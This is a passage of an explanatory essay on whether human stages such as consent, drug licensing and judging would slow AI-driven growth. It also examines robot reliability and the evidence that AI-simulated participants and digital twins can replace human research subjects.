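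Automating a task can take a long time even if it needs only a finite amount of computing power. In one of Bara's examples, physical work needs ten million times as much computing power as cognitive work, and computing power grows by about 22 per cent a year. Machines can take over the cognitive work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92, a gap of about 80 years. These inputs are rough guesses, and the delay is very sensitive to them. If computing power doubled every year, the gap would be about 23 years.

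Consent is more likely than physical work to have an infinite cost, since robots could in principle do physical work. But the result applies only if consent is essential to growth. Restrepo classes judicial work as supplementary, and by the same reasoning a drug licence probably is too, because factories and power stations can multiply without new drugs. The economy in his model could grow very fast even if new treatments took as long as ever to reach patients.

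The need for planning permission is harder to dismiss as a limit on growth. In Restrepo's model, growth comes from computing power, which requires data centres and power stations, and these usually need permission. If voters or officials refuse it, they limit the computing power that is supposed to make human work unnecessary. They could probably slow growth more by refusing sites for data centres than by requiring judges to be human.

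### Objections from the discussants

In *Discussion*, a formal reply to Restrepo's chapter in the same conference volume, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that computing power can replace every kind of work. They give the example of athletes, whose struggle and achievement are the reason people watch sport. When customers value a service because a human provides it, it is hard to say how much computing power would be equivalent.

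However, Thompson and colleagues think output could grow without limit despite this objection. They suggest a looser definition of AGI, under which machines need to do only enough kinds of work to make that happen. People could then keep sport, and perhaps many other activities, without holding back the rest of the economy. This probably makes Restrepo's conclusion about growth more secure, because it no longer depends on his claim about therapists. But the looser definition helps only if growth doesn't depend on the tasks left to people.

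They also doubt two of Restrepo's assumptions. The first is that doubling labour and computing power doubles output, but scarce materials might prevent that. The second is that people keep wanting goods in the same proportions as they get richer. In practice, people with higher incomes spend a larger share on things like health care, education and entertainment. Many customers want a human in these fields, so this shift would strengthen the Baumol effect.

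Thompson and colleagues also question whether computing power will keep growing so fast. Microprocessor performance improved by 52 per cent a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4 per cent a year between 2015 and 2018. Better algorithms have made up for some of this. Between 2014 and 2023 they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a 45-fold increase. But algorithms have theoretical limits too, and without further gains in efficiency, more computing power would cost proportionally more.

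### Finding ways around human constraints

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects limits of this kind to matter most at first. (Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He lists five things that would still limit it: the speed of the outside world, missing data, problems too chaotic to predict, constraints from humans, and the laws of physics. The human constraints include legal requirements for clinical trials, people's reluctance to change their habits, and the behaviour of governments.

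He predicts that AI will gradually find ways around most of these limits, though never around physical laws. For example, AI might develop laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals. It might help improve the trial system or set up new jurisdictions with less bureaucracy, or it might advance the science until trials become cheaper or less necessary.

Amodei expects the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology to take 5 to 10 years with AI. His main argument is that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress, and that a shortage of talent often delays them. For example, scientists knew about CRISPR, a part of bacterial immune systems, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

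He is very sceptical of getting 100 years of progress in a single year, because some experiments have to follow one another and each takes time. He expects AI to increase the amount of research done at once far more than it shortens these sequences. Besiroglu is more optimistic about shortening them. He suggests that engineers who now launch one rocket, watch it explode and redesign it could launch a hundred different designs almost at once, and learn as much as from a longer series of launches. Clancy calls this speculative.

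Amodei argues that much of the delay in clinical trials comes from testing drugs that barely work. A trial needs fewer volunteers to prove a larger effect, and as a rough rule, doubling the effect cuts the number needed to a quarter. He expects AI to produce more drugs with large effects, each taking about a year from start to finish, with many in trials at once.

That would help to prove that a drug works, but would help less to prove that it is safe. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 1,000, investigators need about 3,000 volunteers, however well the drug works. A year per drug is also far from typical. The first trial of pEVAC-PS took about four and a half years to produce results, and at that pace a decade would allow only two rounds of testing.

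*Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), an economist's reply, accepts much of Amodei's essay but expects slower progress because human imperfections and existing laws and institutions are harder to overcome. Amodei's own examples of nuclear power and supersonic flight lend this some support, since he says both technologies work but have had much less impact because of regulation or misplaced fears.

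Amodei's proposed routes also differ in how much AI could do alone. Better laboratory models are a scientific problem, but a better trial system needs regulators to adopt it, and a new jurisdiction needs a government. He adds that a well-behaved AI would not want to break laws or harm people to get its way, so these human constraints would last until people agreed to change them.

### A field without human subjects

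In mathematics, researchers need no volunteers, licences or patients, and AI has advanced very fast. One example is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The schoolbook method for two n-by-n matrices takes about n^3 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs about n^2.81 operations, and by 2024 further work had lowered the exponent to about 2.371, according to Maier (2026), *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

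On 2 October 2026 OpenAI released a machine-generated proof that matrix multiplication is possible with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. On 24 November it released another, showing that no method can achieve a lower exponent. By then several outside researchers had proved the October result in their own ways, and Shpilka (2026) had published an explanation of it within four weeks, *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. OpenAI also formalised the value of the exponent in Lean, a computer language for checking proofs. The validity of these proofs does not depend on who wrote them or on whether people chose to study them.

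Human subjects explain only part of the contrast with the vaccine. Mathematicians also need no laboratories, and a computer can check much of their work. A fusion reactor, like a theorem, needs no human subjects, but engineers still have to build it. The theorem is also an idea and not yet an innovation in the full sense, since Maier expects it to make no difference to practical computing. Mathematics therefore shows how fast AI can go when almost nothing outside the computer holds it back, but not how much of the delay elsewhere is due to people.

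### The state of robots

Most innovation requires physical work, and Restrepo assumes that computers will be able to control machines that do it. Factories are producing growing numbers of humanoid robots, which have roughly human bodies so that they can work in places designed for people. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports an estimate of 16,500 shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, more than four times as many as a year earlier. Almost all come from China. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites another research firm, which counts more than 38,000 so far this year and attributes most of the recent growth to theme parks, shops and public venues.

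The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming* (2026) suggests that humanoid robots may go into homes first. The American company Figure has tested its robots in 30 homes they had never seen, where they tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed the whole task in 56 per cent of trials. A version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour did so in 9 per cent.

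The difference suggests that more data could bring further large gains, but 56 per cent is far too low for most jobs. If each task succeeded or failed independently, a robot with that success rate would complete five tasks in a row only about 6 per cent of the time. To complete all five 90 per cent of the time, it would need a success rate of about 98 per cent on each task.

Researchers disagree about whether training data alone will be enough. The most advanced robots can do complex tasks they have seen before, but even they are very likely to fail at anything outside their training, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Humanoid Robot Hype Outpaces Lab Reality* (2026), a summary of the magazine's reporting. Jonathan Hurst of the robot maker Agility Robotics says the idea that more training data will solve this is fundamentally flawed. However, a model from the company Physical Intelligence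 nearly loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task it had never been trained to do.

For robots to match typical workers by about 2030, as Bayesian Investor expects, they would therefore need to become much more reliable within four years. The field is moving quickly enough to make this possible, but evidence from homes and factories does not yet show that level of reliability. Reliable robots would speed up the laboratory work and manufacturing behind a new vaccine, so trials and approval would account for a larger share of the remaining delay.

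## The case that some stages ought to stay human

A person can accept every forecast of explosive growth and still think a machine should never sentence a prisoner or license a drug. Daniel Susskind gives three reasons, only one of them moral, why people might keep some work for themselves even if machines could do all of it better.

### Susskind's three limits

His general equilibrium limit concerns what happens once wages and prices have adjusted. The best footballer might also be the fastest knitter, but would lose a fortune by giving up football to knit. Similarly, it may be most profitable to use machines where their advantage over people is greatest and leave people the work where it is smallest. This keeps people employed, though possibly at very low wages. It doesn't require any stage to stay human, because nobody minds if a machine takes over the work later.

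The other two limits depend on the difference between the outcome of a task and the process that produces it. Someone who is dying may want relief from pain, which is an outcome, and the company of a person who feels for them, which is part of the process. Under the preference limit, people prefer a human process, for example because they admire the achievement or want empathy. Under the moral limit, they believe a human ought to do the task.

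Susskind admits that the line between a preference and a moral limit can be unclear. One test is whether a person objects to other people's choices. A patient who merely prefers a human therapist has no complaint if a neighbour chooses software, but someone who thinks machines should not sentence offenders objects whenever one does. Preferences therefore explain much of what willing users do, while the moral limit applies mainly to consent and public authority. There are at least four separate grounds for that limit.

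### Rights over one's own body

According to *The ethics of clinical research in the era of COVID-19*, the Belmont Report of 1978, which underlies American research rules, established that research subjects must understand what will happen to them and freely agree to it. The moral idea is that each person has a right not to be injected or cut open, and that only that person can waive it, legal exceptions aside.

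The philosopher Seth Lazar describes consent as making an otherwise impermissible act permissible. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (2022), he argues that consent does this only if the person knows what they are agreeing to and can change their mind, and if others can check that they agreed. For example, if a car's owner is abroad, a neighbour who sees somebody driving it away has reason to intervene unless the driver can show that the owner agreed, perhaps by producing the keys.

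None of this requires a human to collect the consent. Software could explain a trial, test whether the volunteer has understood, record the answer and act on a withdrawal. This argument is therefore a reason to leave the decision to the volunteer, but not a reason to have a nurse collect the consent. It also applies to users who refuse a medical treatment, but not to shoppers who refuse a new kind of tax software.

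This argument gives no reason to keep using human subjects. If a computer model could replace them, no one would need to waive a right. It also doesn't support ethics committees or regulators, who sometimes forbid trials that adults want to join.

A person's consent also cannot cover harm to other people. Lazar's example is personal data, which can reveal things about people who never agreed to share anything. Similarly, a volunteer in a trial of a live vaccine could not consent for neighbours who might catch the vaccine virus. Someone with authority over everyone affected would have to decide.

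### Responsibility for a decision

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh would accept an AI judge if its written opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' opinions do. The philosopher John Tasioulas (2024) objects in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* that an AI judge could not answer for its rulings, even if they were correct and it gave its true reasons for them. A human judge commits to following the law, applying it faithfully and standing by the particular ruling. In his view, a program cannot make such commitments because it cannot reflect on whether it should.

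Tasioulas accepts that people would still be responsible, since they design the system and decide to use it, but says that this is a different kind of responsibility. A judge answers to one person for one decision, while the designers answer to everyone for a system whose individual rulings they often did not foresee.

This ground protects the holders of public authority but not subjects, people who consent or users, because none of them are deciding somebody else's case. It also requires officials to do more than sign, since an official who approves hundreds of machine recommendations a day without reading them is in much the same position as the system's designers.

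The argument is weaker for a drug licence than for a prison sentence. A licence already affects millions of people at once, so an agency head who adopted licensing software might be able to answer for its decisions almost as well as for staff decisions.

### Being judged by a fellow human

Tasioulas also values reciprocity, which he has elsewhere called solidarity. In a trial, the law binds both the defendant and the judge, and both have to give reasons, the defendant for what they did and the judge for the ruling. They are equals in this respect, and a jury extends the relationship to ordinary citizens.

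The psychologist Mandeep Dhami reports that offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge even when they know a human might make more errors. Dhami herself would choose the algorithm. Tasioulas takes the offenders' view as a sign that human judgment has real value, but it could equally be a preference of Susskind's second kind.

Reciprocity is a reason to keep humans in roles that judge a person, such as judge or juror. It is a much weaker reason to keep them on ethics committees and in drug regulation, which judge research plans and products, and no reason to keep them in the other three kinds of stage that require humans.

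Both of Tasioulas's arguments assume that AI lacks rational autonomy, the ability to evaluate its own goals and act on that evaluation. He thinks even AGI, as its proponents usually describe it, would lack this ability, because they define intelligence as skill in reaching whatever goals the system is given. If a future machine did have rational autonomy, the argument from responsibility would be much weaker, and the argument from reciprocity would depend on the judge being human or belonging to the same political community.

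### A say in how others use power

Lazar's main concern is power, which he defines as the ability to shape other people's lives without their being able to shape yours in return. He argues that using power for good ends is usually not enough to justify it. Those who hold it must also follow known rules and be open to challenge, which he calls procedural legitimacy, and they must have authority, which they get when the community authorises them.

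Citizens can check these things only if they can find out how officials reach decisions. Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to select 1,000 litter constables in secret and keeps no record. A constable who orders someone to pick up litter cannot prove that the town granted that power, so in Lazar's view the town has failed to grant it. A real example is Australia's Robodebt system, which sent thousands of people notices that they owed the government money. A court case revealed that the system calculated the debts by averaging incomes, a rule the government had no right to apply.

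Lazar thinks officials owe explanations mainly to the political community. They need not explain every decision as long as they can show how the system works, and he says algorithms could in principle meet this standard. His argument therefore supports keeping humans as the voters and legislators who grant power, but not necessarily as the officials who use it. On this view, a parliament might legitimately let software license drugs if the rules were public and parliament could take the power back.

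In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do. He argues that legitimate decisions must allow people to take part and to understand what is going on, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. He compares this to Amazon's warehouses, where software assigns goods to wherever there is space. The workers know why it does so, but they cannot find anything without the software.

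Requiring a human to review the machine's decisions does not solve Danaher's problem, because the reviewer may be unable to follow the machine's reasoning or may have to rely on a few experts who can. Danaher's argument, like Lazar's, supports preserving citizens' role in public authority, but it gives no reason to keep human subjects, consent or willing users in the process. It could, however, rule out a licensing system that Lazar would allow.

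The theory behind this fourth ground is less settled than the theory of consent. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that writers often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance or accuracy. On this view, an AI regulator could be popular and accurate and still lack legitimacy. The paper also finds that the leading philosophical accounts of state legitimacy are poorly suited to automated decisions. The case for keeping elections and legislation human is clearer. According to a summary by the MINT Lab, Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali argue that language models should not be used to make formal democratic decisions, though the models could help citizens find information and hold leaders to account.

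### Whether better outcomes can settle the matter

Under Susskind's test, a moral objection that gives any weight to outcomes must give way once machines perform well enough. Most of these arguments give outcomes some weight. Tasioulas says that better rulings might outweigh the value of a human judge, and Lazar says that overwhelming stakes can justify power without legitimacy or authority. Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on both procedures and results. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI (2024) proposes only a "qualified" human right to a human decision.

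However, the test assumes that outcomes can keep improving. If human judges decide 95 cases in 100 correctly, even a perfect machine could add only five correct rulings. Someone who values a human hearing for all 100 people more than those five rulings can care about outcomes and still never accept the machine.

Cost and speed are outcomes too, and courts have more room to improve on them than on accuracy. Tasioulas notes that India has a backlog of 30 million court cases and Brazil one of 100 million. Without an AI judge, many people in those cases may wait years for any ruling, which is a much stronger reason to automate than a slightly lower error rate.

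Purists reject the comparison. Immanuel Kant held that something with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, but a person has dignity, which has no equivalent. On this view, operating on someone without permission wrongs them even if it saves their life, and saving more lives does not cancel the wrong. This answer passes Susskind's test, but it means purists must respect a refusal no matter how many people would benefit from overriding it. Purism is easier to defend for consent than for drug licensing, where the official's decision is mainly meant to protect patients.

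### The lives that delay costs

Opponents argue that delay also wrongs people, because some die waiting. The best-known calculation, by Simon Whitney and Carl Schneider, concerns ISIS-2, a 1980s trial of aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks. Doctors in the United States had to obtain full informed consent, while British doctors could tell patients much less. The United States recruited about 400 of the 17,200 patients and Britain about 6,000. Whitney and Schneider estimated that the trial would have finished eight months earlier if Americans had joined at the British monthly rate.

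Hunter (2015), in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, sets out their calculation of how many Americans died as a result:

19,633 eligible patients a month × 5.6% lower mortality × 8 months × 75% increase in use = 6,538 lives

The rounded numbers here actually give about 6,600 deaths, or roughly 825 for each month of delay. The length of the delay is the least certain part. Whitney and Schneider also mention estimates of six and 20 months, which would give about 4,900 and 16,500 deaths.

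Hunter replies that much of this delay came from consent itself, which researchers owe to patients whether or not the law demands it. Only delays from procedures such as committee review should therefore count against regulation. This is a fair defence of the regulators, but it does not reduce the number of deaths, and anyone who insists on consent has to accept some of them.

He also points out that most trials don't find a treatment that saves lives, so delaying them doesn't cause deaths. If one trial in 50 found a benefit as large as that of ISIS-2 and the rest found nothing, a month's delay would cause about 16 deaths per trial on average. That is far fewer than 825, but it would still add up to many deaths across hundreds of trials.

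Hunter also argues that researchers work on other projects while they wait, so they complete roughly as much research overall. This doesn't address the delay to each treatment. If every treatment arrives 77 days late, the average time applications spent in ethics review in New South Wales in 2012, patients who need it during those 77 days still go without. The harm from this delay would grow if AI produced more treatments that work.

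In a review of Whitney's book on ethics review, Astral Codex Ten says that the stricter American system since the 1990s probably prevents fewer than ten deaths a decade and causes tens of thousands. Hunter concedes that there is little direct evidence of the benefits. A count of deaths, however, leaves out people whom researchers use without permission but do not physically harm, and for a purist, protecting them is one of the main reasons to require consent. *Science Is the Thing*, a 2025 paper, still asks how much protection is enough and what is lost by providing it.

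### Required stages that limit nothing

Even people who insist that a stage stay human can want it to be quick, and a stage that is quick enough isn't a bottleneck. Britain's RECOVERY trial of COVID-19 treatments shows how quick a morally required stage can be.

The RECOVERY investigators started recruiting nine days after they submitted their plan (*Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*). They still obtained approval from the medicines regulator and an ethics committee, and written consent from every patient or a legal representative (*Convalescent plasma in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)*). Recruitment began on 19 March 2020, and 11,303 patients had joined by 8 June. On 16 June the investigators announced that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among patients who needed help breathing (*Improving patient recruitment to randomised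 trials can be cost-effective*).

The pandemic was unusual because hospitals were full of eligible patients and everyone wanted a fast answer. Consent can also slow a trial because some people refuse to join. If half of those who joined RECOVERY had refused, recruiting the same number would have taken about twice as long. And if AI shortened everything else, even nine days of paperwork could become a large part of the total time.

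But consenting took very little of the trial's time. If each conversation and signature took half an hour, that comes to about 24 minutes a day at each of the 176 hospitals over the 81 days to 8 June, and staff could talk to new patients while earlier ones were receiving treatment. Dropping consent would not have shortened the investigators' wait for patients to arrive, or the 28 days they then had to wait to see whether each patient survived.

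## Whether simulated people can stand in for human subjects

Researchers study human subjects to get information, so a model that could predict well enough how people respond to a vaccine or a reminder to pay tax could in principle replace them. Researchers would then not need to recruit anyone or put anyone at risk. Models are already useful for predicting what people say and do. In medicine, models and other substitutes help mainly before the first volunteer receives a dose.

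### How researchers make and score a simulated participant

A simulated participant is an AI model that researchers prompt or train to answer as a particular person or type of person would. The simplest method is to describe someone in the prompt, for example a 45-year-old nurse in Ohio who votes Republican, and show the model the question or message that real participants would see. Researchers repeat this with thousands of descriptions that together match the make-up of the population. A digital twin imitates one real individual, and researchers usually create it by putting that person's answers to earlier questions in the prompt.

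Researchers can also fine-tune a model by training it further on people's past answers. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues used 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. In studies left out of the training data, their best model's predictions matched human answers 36 per cent better.

To score a simulated participant, researchers hold back some human answers and compare them with the model's. There are several ways to do this, and a model can do well on one and badly on another:

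- **Accuracy** is how close each simulated answer is to the real one. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when its human answered 5 is off by a sixth of the scale, so its accuracy is 0.83.
- **Correlation** shows whether the twins with high scores belong to the people with high scores.
- **Treatment effect** is the difference an intervention makes to the average answer, which researchers compare between the real and simulated groups.

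People don't always repeat their own answers, so some researchers compare how well simulated twins predict a person's answers with how well the person's own earlier answers do. Joon Sung Park and colleagues built twins of about 1,000 people from long interviews. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports that the twins predicted survey answers 85 per cent as well as the people's own answers from two weeks earlier did.

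### The digital-twin study

Interest in simulated subjects grew after 2023, when Argyle and colleagues found that GPT-3 could approximate the survey answers of different social groups and the economist John Horton used models to simulate economic behaviour. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate 70 American survey experiments and found a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and actual effects.

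The version published in 2026, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, confirmed that the correlation stayed high for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended. But the model consistently overestimated effect sizes. Simulations can also produce effects that don't exist. Hullman and colleagues describe a test on 156 published experiments in which models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects, but also found significant effects in up to 83 per cent of cases where people had shown none.

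The largest test of digital twins is *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). The researchers invited Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences to take part in 19 new studies. These studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article. The researchers then put the same questions to the participants' digital twins. The table compares the twins with simpler alternatives.

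| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The twins were 75 per cent accurate, but random answers reach 63 per cent. Adding the 500 answers to the demographic facts barely improved accuracy, although it did help to distinguish one person from another. Peng and colleagues calculate that the twins' average answer was about as reliable as the average of ten real people. They also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the best correlation from any set-up was 0.23.

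They identified five distortions. The twins' answers varied too little, with a narrower spread than the human answers on 154 of 164 outcomes. They were also stereotyped, closer to the answers of a model given only demographic facts than to those of the real people. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Their opinions were slanted, for example towards accepting hiring algorithms. Finally, their answers were too rational and too well informed.

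The uneven accuracy undermines one of the main attractions of simulation, that it might let researchers study people who are hard to recruit. If those people are poorer or less educated than average, their twins are probably among the least reliable.

### How much depends on the set-up

Anyone who simulates participants must choose a model, a prompt and several technical settings. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, tested how much these choices change the results. In a sample of 85 people, belief in a just world had a correlation of 0.26 with a measure of racial preference. Cummins simulated the same people in 252 ways, varying the model, the randomness or reasoning setting, the personal details in the prompt and the number of questions in each request. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. In the most accurate set-up the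 correlation was 0.24, but raising the randomness setting from 1 to 1.5 changed it to −0.18.

Some of this apparent error comes from the small human sample. When Cummins split the 85 people in half, one half predicted the other's correlation only slightly better than a typical simulation did. Still, a researcher who tried many set-ups and reported one could get almost any result. Cummins also reran part of Argyle and colleagues' work in 66 ways, and the match with the human pattern ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

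Choosing the set-up whose answers look most like real people's, a natural safeguard, can make estimates of treatment effects less accurate. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on 11 ways of changing people's views and behaviour on climate change. The models' answers were about as realistic as those of simple statistical formulas fitted to human data, but the models' errors on treatment effects were twice as large. Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers made the estimates of those effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons.

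The models were least accurate at simulating people's behaviour. Belief in climate change correlated only weakly with action among real participants (0.11), but the correlation was at least 0.39 in the simulations. A government that relied on such a simulation might pay for a campaign that changed people's beliefs but not their behaviour. Li and Ji used small, older models, so the size of these errors may be out of date. Their warning about how to choose a set-up probably still applies, because it concerns what researchers check rather than how capable the model is.

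### Forecasting the result directly

A model can also predict an experiment's result without simulating anyone. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans that economists had registered for their experiments and compared the forecasts with results that appeared after the models' training data ended. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts about 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals differ). Using the average effect from the other papers as the forecast gave a median error of 0.082.

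One way to judge such a forecast is by how many people an experiment would need to match its accuracy. Vivalt's average squared errors, after allowing for chance in the experiments themselves, imply about 140 people in each of two groups. That is impressive for a forecast that costs almost nothing, but always predicting no effect would be as accurate as an experiment with about 50 people in each group, because most of the effects were small.

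The forecasts also came with ranges, which contained the true result about as often as they should. The ranges were wider for effects that were harder to predict, so researchers could use the forecasts to decide which questions most need human subjects. Vivalt asks whether experiments with such predictable results are worth running, and suggests that economists try more ambitious ones.

### Correcting a large simulated sample with a small human one

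Researchers can also use a small number of real answers to correct a large number of simulated ones. Suppose a health department wants to know how willing people are to accept a new vaccine, on a scale from 0 to 10. A model predicts the answers of 50,000 people, with an average of 6.0. Researchers then ask 500 people from the same population. Their real answers average 5.2, but the model's predictions for them average 5.9. The predictions are 0.7 too high on average, so the researchers subtract 0.7 from 6.0 and report 5.3.

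This correction removes the model's average error, however large it is. The number of people it saves depends on r, the correlation between the predictions and the real answers. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a simple rule for cases where the simulated sample is much larger than the human one and the predictions have the best possible weight:

People needed = people needed without a model × (1 − r²)

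| Correlation (r) | People needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 960 |
| 0.5 | 750 |
| 0.7 | 510 |
| 0.9 | 190 |

At the average correlation in Peng and colleagues' study, about 0.2, a survey of 1,000 people could leave out only 40 of them. Leaving out half would require a correlation of about 0.7.

Digital twins can reduce the number of people an experiment needs only if their answers correlate with those of their human counterparts among people who received the same treatment. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, measured this correlation for 12 classic effects, using twins from the same group of Americans. In one experiment, changing the wording of a choice shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and their twins' answers by 0.94. The twins got the average effect roughly right, but the correlation between individual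 people and their twins was 0.003, so using them would not have reduced the number of participants needed.

Across the 12 effects, the median correlation was 0.028. The highest was 0.26, which would reduce the number of people needed by at most 6.7 per cent, and in that experiment the twins' average effect went in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues also tested whether twins could make up for the missing people in a study that had recruited only 90 per cent of its intended participants. That would require a correlation of about 0.32, and the twins never made up the shortfall in 500 repeated tests of each effect at the original study sizes.

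Because these twins used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, Wang and colleagues ran a second test with newer models. It covered what Democrats and Republicans think of each other, a topic where knowing someone's party should help. GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation, 0.22, and no model could have cut the number of participants needed by more than 6.9 per cent. Stronger models may do better, but the results so far suggest that replacing individual participants with simulated ones only slightly reduces the number of people an experiment needs.

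### Simulated control groups

Most trials compare people who receive a treatment with a control group who don't. The control group should be easier to simulate, because records of past patients show what usually happens without the new treatment. Outside medicine, Vivalt mentions work by Chetty and colleagues that used digital twins to predict how people in job training would have fared without it.

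Simulated controls could greatly reduce the number of people a trial needs. Suppose a trial has 200 treated patients and 200 controls. If a model could predict the controls' average outcome exactly, the trial would need only 100 treated patients and no controls to be just as precise, because chance variation among the controls would no longer add to the error.

But any error in the model's prediction becomes an error in the measured effect. If the model predicts that 20 per cent of untreated patients will die and the true figure is 16 per cent, a useless drug will appear to save four patients in every hundred. Past records can mislead in this way when ordinary care improves, as it did for COVID-19 once doctors knew that dexamethasone worked. A small real control group lets investigators find and correct the error, as in the vaccine survey. The reduction in real subjects again depends on how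 well the model predicts individual patients.

A simulated control group also doesn't help investigators find a new drug's side effects, so they would still need just as many treated volunteers to detect the rare ones.

### Organ chips and animal tests

Companies have traditionally tested a drug's safety on animals before giving it to people. Alternatives include computer models and organ chips, small devices in which living human cells imitate part of an organ. Developing one kind of antibody drug typically uses 144 primates, which cost up to $50,000 each, or up to $7.2 million in total, according to Nexithon Technologies' *FDA Renamed 'Animal' Out of the Rulebook. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026).

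In September 2026 the FDA issued a rule that replaces terms such as "animal tests" in its regulations with "nonclinical tests", which include methods that don't use animals. The FDA (2026) also published 25 examples of how developers have used such methods. The new wording follows a law that Congress passed nearly four years earlier, in December 2022. The rule doesn't ban animal studies or change the standard of evidence. It applies only to tests that come before human trials, so a company still has to test its drug on people.

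Each new method also has to be shown to work. In a study of 27 drugs, a liver chip made by Emulate detected 87 per cent of the harmful ones and flagged none of the safe ones. If 10 of 100 new drugs would damage the liver, a chip that accurate would catch about nine of them before anyone took them. But 27 drugs is a small test, and Nexithon Technologies reported in October that the FDA had not yet formally qualified the chip. Differences between countries are another obstacle, according to RAPS's *Experts say FDA’s plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success*. A company that wants to sell a drug worldwide may still need animal data for another regulator.

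Organ chips could spare volunteers from some harmful drugs, but they might not reduce the total number of volunteers. If better laboratory tests make it cheaper to get a drug ready for human trials, more drugs may reach that stage, and their developers may compete for the same patients.

### New interventions need people most

Researchers can trust any of these substitutes only where someone has checked it against people, and nobody has done that for a new intervention. Hullman and colleagues argue that a model's agreement with human results in past studies cannot guarantee that it will be unbiased in the next one. They consider simulation alone useful for exploring ideas but not for confirming them.

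People tend to stay with whichever option is already selected for them. Peng and colleagues found that the twins showed this tendency strongly in a well-known published experiment but not in a newly designed one, probably because the model's training data included the published result. A researcher who had checked the twins only on the published experiment would have wrongly trusted them on the new one.

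Vivalt's results are the best evidence on the other side, since memory cannot explain accurate forecasts of results that were not yet public. But most new economic policies probably resemble ones economists have already studied, while a new vaccine may have much less in common with earlier ones. When the Cambridge team began testing pEVAC-PS, there were no results from similar vaccines to check a model against.

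Defenders of simulation can reply that researchers need fewer human subjects if they use them only to check ideas a model has already picked out. Suppose researchers have 100 ideas for encouraging vaccination, and a proper test of each takes 1,000 people. Testing them all would take 100,000 people, but testing only the ten that a model rates most promising would take 10,000. The model only has to predict which ideas are likely to work best, not how any individual will behave. GPT-4 predicted the results of studies that tested many interventions at once about as well as the pooled forecasts of experts did.

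Models can also prevent researchers from wasting participants on flawed studies. In *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026) ask 50 simulated participants to reason through a draft questionnaire, then look for questions that the participants interpret differently. This works even if the simulated answers are unrealistic, because a question with several plausible readings needs rewriting anyway. Twelve researchers who tried the system found it useful, and it often caught problems that they otherwise discovered only by trying the study on real people.

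This reply is convincing for surveys, messages and many economic policies. In these fields, AI could greatly increase the number of ideas that researchers test with the same number of people. The main risk is that a model rejects the best idea because it is unlike anything in the training data. Researchers could reduce that risk by also testing some of the ideas the model is least certain about.

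The reply is weaker for medicine. Better screening would mean fewer failed trials, but each drug that passed would still need enough volunteers to show that it was safe, and their bodies would take as long as ever to respond. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) recommends replacing some human answers with corrected predictions, but says that claims about safety need separate confirmation in people.

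## Whether informed consent can be waived, broadened or delegated

As long as new drugs have to be tested in people, somebody has to ask those people for their consent. The rules on consent have changed several times since 1947, and the changes are some evidence of how firmly societies hold to the requirement.

### From Nuremberg to the Common Rule

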